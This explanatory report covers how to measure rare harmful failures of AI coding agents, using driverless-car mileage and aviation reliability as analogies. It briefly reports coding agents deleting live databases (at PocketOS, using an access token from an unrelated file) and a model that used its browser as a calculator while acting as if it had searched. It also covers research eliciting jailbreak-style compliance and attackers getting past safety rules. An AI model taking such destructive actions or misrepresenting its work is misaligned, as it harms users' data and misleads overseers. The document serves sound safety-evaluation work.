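In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a policy research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. By the rule of three, cars that caused no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

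Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If h is the human rate and v the rate for driverless cars, the required mileage is

n = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × v/(h − v)²

The third column of the table gives the result for cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

| Outcome | Miles without an event to match the human rate | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
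|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The formula has only one variance term because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known. Official statistics cover trillions of miles, so the chance error in that rate is tiny. If the human rate had to come from a control arm of the same size, as in an A/B test, each arm would need about 25 billion miles to show the improvement in the death rate. A well-measured baseline therefore greatly reduces the driving needed, but it can go out of date. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock warn that it could keep changing.

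### What the driverless mileage shows so far

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires if there are no deaths. *Data*, a Tucson newspaper article, found one death in federal reports of Waymo crashes between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car struck him. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one raises the required mileage to about 435 million.

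The next table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The last row uses the national death rate.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
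| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Death | about 3 | at least 1 | too few to tell |

There are now plenty of events for injuries and airbag deployments. Serious crashes are few, but three against an expected 58 still imply a reduction of roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. Individual cities can also have too few events. In an earlier update, Waymo reported that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over its mileage in Atlanta, while its own cars had none. Drivers no safer than average would have had none 30% of the time.

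Evidence on serious injuries took longer to gather than evidence on injuries in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Their 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

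Waymo staff wrote those studies, but an independent one also found lower crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

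Driverless-car companies must report even minor scrapes that most drivers would not, so the institute had to decide which crashes to count. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on the study, explains that the institute's researchers read the incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted only 22% of 736 crashes. A mistake in this judgement would not cancel out, because it affects only the driverless side of the comparison. But to erase the difference, the researchers would have had to overlook more than two-thirds of Waymo's police-reportable crashes. Human drivers would have had about 203 such crashes over the same distance, based on the rate of 4.06 per million miles in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

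For other companies even this comparison is impossible, because they don't have to disclose their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data but cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often.

### Why the driving comparison was easier than an A/B test

Waymo could reach a conclusion about serious injuries because the difference was large. If its cars had been only 20% safer than human drivers, it would have needed about 590 million miles to show this with 80% power, more than twice what it has driven. But the coding-agent company is looking for a small difference between two similar versions of its own product.

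Waymo would face the same difficulty in comparing two releases of its software. Detecting a doubling of its current rate of serious crashes would require each release to drive about 2.1 billion miles, enough to produce about 24 such crashes at the current rate and 47 at twice that rate. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so the comparison would take about 20 years. Detecting a doubling in crashes with any injury would take about 17 weeks.

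The difference between 20 years and 17 weeks explains the appeal of counting milder events. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent many driverless-car crashes from being fatal. Waymo argued in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events.

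Milder events are useful only if their rate changes along with the rate of serious harm. In Waymo's case both fell, but by different amounts. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. A new version of a coding agent could make small mistakes less often but serious ones more often.

Some miles are also riskier than others, as are some sessions. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but says the available traffic data do not let it adjust for the time of day. An A/B test does not need such corrections, because it assigns users at random. But there appears to be no public record of how often human developers accidentally destroy data, so the company could not compare its agent with people as Waymo does.

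### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*) and Littlewood and Strigini (*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*) argued that testing cannot show that software meets such a target.

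By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate below one per billion hours with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running day and night. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the driving-safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set test distances. The formula is valid only if the test covers the hazards that occur in real use. Testers also cannot simply extend the test after a failure, because the extra chance to pass would make them more likely to approve an unsafe system.

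Butler and Finelli rejected the idea that designers could get round the problem by having separate teams write several versions of the software, so that one can take over if another fails. Suppose each of two versions fails in one hour out of 30,000. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. But the failures might not be independent, for example because both teams misread the same ambiguous requirement. Tests can measure each version's failure rate, but showing that failures are independent at such low rates takes as long as the test the designers wanted to avoid.

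If a coding agent deletes important data in 100 sessions per million and backups fail independently 1% of the time, permanent losses should occur about once per million sessions. At PocketOS, a coding agent deleted a volume that also held backups, so the two failures were not independent.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that a clean record alone is weak evidence of future reliability. Someone who initially considers all failure rates equally likely, then observes t hours without a failure, should put the probability of another s hours without one at t/(t + s). After a billion clean hours, the odds of another billion are only even. Similarly, three million clean sessions would give the coding agent even odds of three million more. For a 95% chance of getting through a year of one billion sessions without a destructive action, the agent would first need 19 billion clean sessions.

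Better prior evidence improves those odds. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a driverless car on the road without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the mileage adds to engineers' existing confidence. The message concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

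Littlewood and Strigini also considered good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts fail together. They concluded that combining such evidence with testing justifies stronger claims than testing alone, but not a claim of a failure rate near one per billion hours. They accepted no substitute for demonstrating such a rate. In practice, aviation authorities judge critical software largely by how its makers specified, reviewed and tested it, without calculating its failure rate.

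The coding-agent company has a less demanding target. A product with a million sessions a day collects three million in three days, so testing can put a useful bound on the rate of harm if the agent is very safe. The bigger problem is that the agent keeps changing, whereas a vaccine stays the same long enough for evidence from millions of doses to apply to the next person who receives it. Waymo combines the mileage from all its software releases because splitting it would leave too few events. The combined record shows how safe the service has been overall, but Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment of each new release before the cars use it.

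The company could combine versions in the same way to estimate its overall rate of destructive actions, but it would not learn from that whether removing confirmations makes the current model more dangerous. If it replaces its model every 82 days, the interval between OpenAI's two releases, it can finish the 47-day test for a baseline of one per million with a single model. During the 330-day test for a baseline of ten per million, it would replace the model four times.

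## Designs that need fewer sessions

An evenly split test needs 47 million sessions to detect a rise from one to two destructive actions per million, and far more to detect the same absolute increase from a higher baseline. A company can reduce the number of sessions by taking the old version's rate from past data, ignoring sessions that the change cannot affect, or running the agent offline, where failures are easier to produce. Each method relies on an assumption that a randomised test on all live traffic does not need.

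### Past data as the baseline

A company that has kept and labelled all its past sessions may know the old version's rate almost exactly. It can then give the new version to everyone and compare the count with the known rate. The number of sessions it needs is

n = (z_alpha √p0 + z_beta √(p0 + d))²/d²

The first square root reflects the spread of the count if the rate has stayed the same, and the second its spread if the rate has risen. For a rise from one to two per million, the numerator is (1.96 + 0.84 × 1.41)², or 9.9, so the company needs 9.9 million sessions instead of 47 million. This design saves the control arm's sessions and avoids the chance variation in that arm's count. With only 10 and 20 expected events, the bell curve approximation slightly underestimates the sessions needed, and an exact calculation gives about 11 million. At a million sessions a day, the test would take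 11 days instead of 47.

The saving depends on the background rate staying the same. With 9.9 million sessions, the alarm goes off at 17 events. If the background rate has risen from 1 to 1.5 per million since the company measured it, a new version that adds no harm will trigger the alarm 32% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 0.5 per million, a version that adds one event per million will trigger it only 32% of the time.

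Changes of this size are plausible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI model releases. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came between models. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during deployment, which may explain some of the variation.

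Keeping a few users on the old version would not reveal such a change. If 5% of 11 million sessions used the old version, they would contain about half a destructive action on average.

If the baseline is ten per million and is known from past data, the test needs 81 million sessions instead of 330 million. However, a 10% change in the baseline would be as large as the increase the company is looking for. At a baseline of 100 per million, a 1% change would be enough. Past data are therefore most useful when the baseline is close to zero or the company is looking for a much larger increase.

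### Counting only the sessions a change can affect

Suppose the company removes only the confirmation before the agent changes a database, which comes up in 2% of sessions. If the whole rise of one per million comes from those sessions, the rate in them rises by 50 per million. With a background rate of ten per million in every kind of session, the sample-size formula gives 220,000 affected sessions per arm. The company has to run 11 million sessions per arm to collect them, compared with 165 million if it analyses every session.

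The expected counts in the affected sessions are only about 2 and 13, but the exact conditional test has 78% power. This design needs fewer sessions because it excludes background events in the other 98% of sessions, which add chance variation but no information about the change.

Analyzing only the affected 2% of sessions doesn't reduce the required sample size if all the background events occur in those sessions. The other sessions then contain no events, so discarding them removes no variation. The background rate in the affected sessions is 500 per million, and detecting a rise of 50 per million requires 3.3 million affected sessions per arm, or 165 million total sessions per arm.

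If b is the share of background events that occur in the affected sessions, the number of sessions per arm is

n = (z_alpha + z_beta)² (2bp0 + d)/d²

The share of sessions that the change affects cancels out of this formula, so only the affected sessions' share of background events matters. The table shows this for a baseline of ten events per million sessions.

| Share of background events in affected sessions | Sessions per arm |
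|---|---|
| 100% | 165 million |
| 50% | 86 million |
| 10% | 24 million |
| 2% | 11 million |
| None | 7.9 million |

Removing all confirmations would probably put the company near the top of this table. The old version requires confirmation before risky commands, which include most destructive actions, so the affected sessions would contain most of the background events. Removing one narrow confirmation would be more likely to reduce the number of sessions needed.

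The company also has to identify affected sessions in the same way in both arms. The new version must record each point where the old version would have asked, even though the user sees nothing. Both versions behave identically until the first such point, so reaching it does not depend on the version. The analysis also assumes that the change has no effect in other sessions. A developer who gets used to fewer interruptions might start giving the agent riskier work in every session, and the analysis would miss the resulting damage in the sessions it excludes.

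### Replaying logged sessions

All the live designs still expose users to the new version, and every triggered analysis needs at least about eight million sessions per arm. Offline tests avoid this exposure, but for each one the company needs to know whether the result applies to a fixed set of prompts or to real traffic, whether it covers long sequences of actions, and what happens when users attempt a kind of task that the test doesn't include.

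In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's logged runs under a changed rule. They stop each replay at the first step where the new rule would have given a different result from the old one. A run with no difference keeps its logged outcome. If the new rule would have ended the run, any harm that had already happened still counts. If the agent would have carried on differently, they restore a saved copy of its environment at that step and let the agent continue.

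A test of this method used 7,200 logged runs in an isolated command-line environment. A second model had scored the risk of each command, and two proposed rules would refuse commands above a set score and let the agent try something else. The table compares the predicted share of runs with a harmful action to the share in live runs.

| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refusal | 14% | 41% |
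| Harm rate, possible range from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm rate, log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

To be accepted, a rule had to have a harm rate of at most 25%, with an allowance for chance error, and a minimum rate of task success. The log alone was not enough to decide on either rule. With the reruns, Zhao and colleagues rejected the lenient rule and accepted the strict one, and the live runs led to the same decisions. Once the log existed, the reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. A cruder replay that treated every refusal as the end of the run estimated the lenient rule's harm rate at 24.5% and would have led to its approval.

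The coding-agent company could use this method to study missing confirmations. If a user approved every command in a logged session, the new version would have run the same commands, so the outcome is already in the log. If the user refused a command, the company has to restore the session to that point and run the command on a copy of the user's files.

In principle, the saving is large. Harm that occurs before the versions diverge is the same for both, so it cancels out. If all the remaining harm came from missing confirmations, 7.9 million logged sessions would be enough at any baseline, as they would be in a live test with a baseline of zero. If 2% of those sessions needed a rerun, the company would run the agent only 158,000 times.

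The copies would have to be extremely accurate, though. In four comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the reruns predicted. That gap is small relative to harm rates of 16% or 29%, but it equals 1,000 to 8,000 events per million runs. If 2% of sessions were rerun, an error of one in 20,000 in the reruns' harm rate would be as large as a rise of one per million sessions. Zhao and colleagues prove that no number of reruns can give a reliable answer when the restored environment could be wrong by as much as the margin under test.

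Their other experiments show how easily the match can fail:

- When they told the agent about the new rule, it abandoned more runs than the replay predicted. The company would face the same problem if it mentioned the missing confirmations in the agent's instructions.
- When one agent took over another's work, a test from a clean workspace gave a harm rate of 17.8%, compared with 11.5% in live runs. Starting from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace gave 11.8–11.9%.
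- When they removed the timing of harm from the log, the lowest harm limit they could certify for a rule that stops runs rose from 6.4% to 15.9%, because they could no longer tell whether the harm came before the stop.

A new model is much harder to test this way than a new rule. In the same study, a new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so none of the logged outcomes could be reused and every run would have had to start again.

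Williams and colleagues tested new models by taking a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and having the new model write the next reply. They estimated the rate of each kind of misbehaviour from these replies and compared the estimates with the rates in real use. All four models were already public when the researchers made the final estimates, but for GPT-5.4, the newest, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction was correct 84% of the time.

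The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 17 cases per million, and the real rate was 352, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error in any forecast would have been about 2.5-fold, which could still hide a doubling of the rate.

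These forecasts use real traffic, but each covers only a single reply. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and letting an unreleased agent make them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network services. When a judging model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that rare deletions occur as often in simulated runs as in real ones.

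Replay also covers only the work that people gave the old version. If a faster agent attracts people who run it on live databases, the log will not include their tasks. Replay can also miss rare failures in existing kinds of work. Williams and colleagues note that a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare failures more common in a test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the company builds a modified agent that fails more often. It runs this agent k times and estimates the real agent's failure rate as

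(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if run i contains a failure and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the real agent produces exactly that run, and q(xᵢ) is the same probability for the modified agent. A failure that the modification made 100,000 times as likely therefore counts as 1/100,000 of a failure.

Suppose the real agent deletes the wrong folder once in a million runs of a task, and the modified agent does so once in ten. In 1,000 runs of the modified agent, the company expects 100 deletions, each with a weight of 1/100,000. The total weight is 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of one per million. This estimate is typically off by about 10%, and ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs for the same precision.

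Now suppose the real agent also overwrites a database once in a million runs, so its total failure rate is two per million, but the modified agent does this only once in 100,000 runs. In 99% of tests of 1,000 runs, no database will be overwritten, and the estimate will be about one per million, half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single overwrite has a weight of 0.1 and raises the estimate to about 101 per million. The estimates are correct on average, but the company would have no warning that its own was wrong, because the 100 deletions would make it look precise.

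*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

To make compliance more common, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they also blended the steered model with the original or switched back to the original partway through an answer. Their estimates from 1,000 steered answers per request generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in the 10,000 ordinary ones, so the comparison provides little evidence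 about rates far below one in 10,000.

Each estimate also applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer, but for one of the paraphrases the estimate was 19%. A company that measured only the original wording would badly underestimate the rate among users who asked in their own words.

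Later methods work for rarer events. Steering usually requires examples of the failure, which may not exist if it is rare enough. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain the model's weights to make the event more likely, while limiting how far the model moves from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events in one test family with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Estimates with that margin of error could distinguish a rate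 of one per million from one per thousand, but not from two per million.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) comes closer to the problem of comparing two versions. Its method takes a model before and after extra training that makes a failure rarer, and reverses the change in word probabilities until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate there, then uses the probabilities of the failing answers to work out how fast the rate falls on the way back to each version. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to about one in 100,000.

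The problem with the overwritten database also appeared in these experiments. In one coding task, the amplified model's failures included none of the failing programs that the real model had written, and the reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of the true rate. In another, it was 11 times the true rate. The method's estimates, which use the trend instead of reweighting, were 1.31 and 0.86 times the true rates. When the amplified model's failures included nearly all of the real model's, reweighting was usually more accurate than the trend, and one of the trend estimates was five times too high.

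Reichherzer and colleagues' method can't measure the effect of removing confirmations. It amplifies a difference between two sets of model weights, and the two versions of the coding agent may use the same model.

Long sequences of actions make importance sampling harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the ratio were 1.1 at each of 61 tool calls, the average number in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, the weight would be over 300. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but tested only single replies, and Yang and colleagues' tests use a fixed input. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues compared ways to sample rare behaviours on 21 simple tasks, using a billion labelled answers as a reference. They found no method that was both efficient and faithful to the real model's failures.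 Even when a method guarantees that its estimate has finite variance, the estimate can be unstable with a limited number of runs, as Lorek, Nowak and colleagues point out in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026).

### Oversampling risky tasks and splitting failures into stages

The company could also keep the agent unchanged and test more sessions that have access to live databases, then weight each result by how common such sessions are in real use. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and other machinery, describes this approach for a car's cruise control and a drone. Engineers first search for conditions near the edge of safe operation, then draw part of the test from those conditions and part from normal use. Including normal use limits the error if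 the search missed important conditions. The result is an upper bound on the failure rate in normal use, provided that the simulator is realistic and the engineers know what normal use looks like.

This gives the company the rate it wants, for real traffic instead of a fixed prompt. It still cannot cover a task missing from the company's description of real use. A similar problem arises if the company predicts the new version's behaviour by reweighting the old version's logs. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that if the old agent never takes a certain action in a certain situation, more of its logs will not show what happens when the new agent takes it.

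Another approach breaks a rare failure into stages. Suppose a destructive action requires the agent to reach a live system, find a credential that permits deletion and then use it, and that each stage succeeds in one out of 100 runs that reach it. The overall rate is one per million. With 10,000 runs at each stage, the company would see about 100 successes per stage and could estimate the overall rate to within about 17%. Ordinary sampling would need about 33 million runs for the same precision.

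*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called subset simulation, to estimate how often people would get past a language model's safety rules if a given share of them were attackers. It learns to score how close a conversation is to a violation and uses that score to define the stages. With at least one attacker per 1,000 users, its estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 2.6%. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so this shows only that the method agreed with the best available figures.

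Every important route to the failure has to pass through the stages. An agent can delete a developer's local files without a credential for a live system, so the example above would miss that damage. Wang and colleagues also assumed the share of attackers in their calculation rather than observing it in real traffic.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Most tasks give an agent almost no opportunity to do harm, so the risk may come mainly from a few unusual ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst inputs will be when a model receives far more inputs than its developer can test. They first estimate each test input's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. These estimates provide information even if no test run has failed.

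The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which makes the upper end of the distribution roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of inputs. It then fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

For example, suppose the riskiest one in 100 test tasks has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in tasks. The riskiest task in 10,000 would then have a failure probability of about 0.2%, the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5%.

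Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Across all their experiments, they made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many inputs as they had tested.

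A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is too imprecise to detect a doubling of the failure rate, but the company can still use it to recognize when a test without failures is falsely reassuring. If the company sampled tasks from real sessions, it could also forecast the overall failure rate for real traffic. It would have to estimate a failure probability for each task, which for a multi-step agent requires many complete runs or an importance-sampling method that works on long runs.

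The forecast assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and it may be wrong even when they do. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to misbehave. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this example to explain why a line through ordinary inputs can underestimate the worst case. The paper also reports a test of eleven models on real prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, which measured the chance that each reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model.

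Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model itself, because a better forecasting formula can't help if ordinary inputs provide no information about rare ones. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block adjustments that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier.

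The retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that had to cross a grid with rare traps. The grid test involves a sequence of actions, though a grid is far simpler than a developer's computer. The training inputs included the rare kinds of task, and a company can't include a kind it hasn't thought of. Retraining would also change the product, so the company would need to check what else the retraining had altered.

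### Tracing one incident to its cause

Engineers can learn from a single destructive action without estimating a rate. If they have a complete record, they can find the command that did the damage, the permission that allowed it and the point at which the old version would have asked the user. This can establish that the new version is capable of causing the damage by that route. If the old version could not have taken that route, even one incident shows that the rate of damage by that route has risen from zero.

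The cause is usually less certain when a confirmation is missing, because the user might have approved the command anyway. Suppose the company finds 50 destructive actions in ten million sessions of the new version, all at points where the old version would have asked for confirmation. If users would have refused 14% of those commands, close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the missing confirmations caused about seven of the 50 actions, or 0.7 per million sessions. If users would have refused half, the missing confirmations caused 25, or 2.5 per million. The company can't tell from the incident records which refusal rate is right.

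Tracing incidents also misses any harm that the new version prevents. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts, so people who receive fewer prompts might read the remaining ones more carefully. An A/B test would measure the net effect.

If the company has saved the agent's environment from just before the incident, it can run both versions from that point many times. Suppose the new version deletes the data in 20 of 100 runs and the old version in 2 of 100. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so 200 runs are enough to show a difference that would take millions of ordinary sessions to detect. The result applies only to that situation, which the company chose because the new version had failed there. Also rerunning incidents that happened under the old version would make the comparison fairer.

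Incident tracing is most useful for deciding what to fix. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development databases from its live ones only after a coding agent had deleted live data. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database using an access token from an unrelated file. A company that finds such a token can restrict its permissions, then attempt the same deletion on a copy of the database to check that it now fails. This test needs no baseline rate or control arm.
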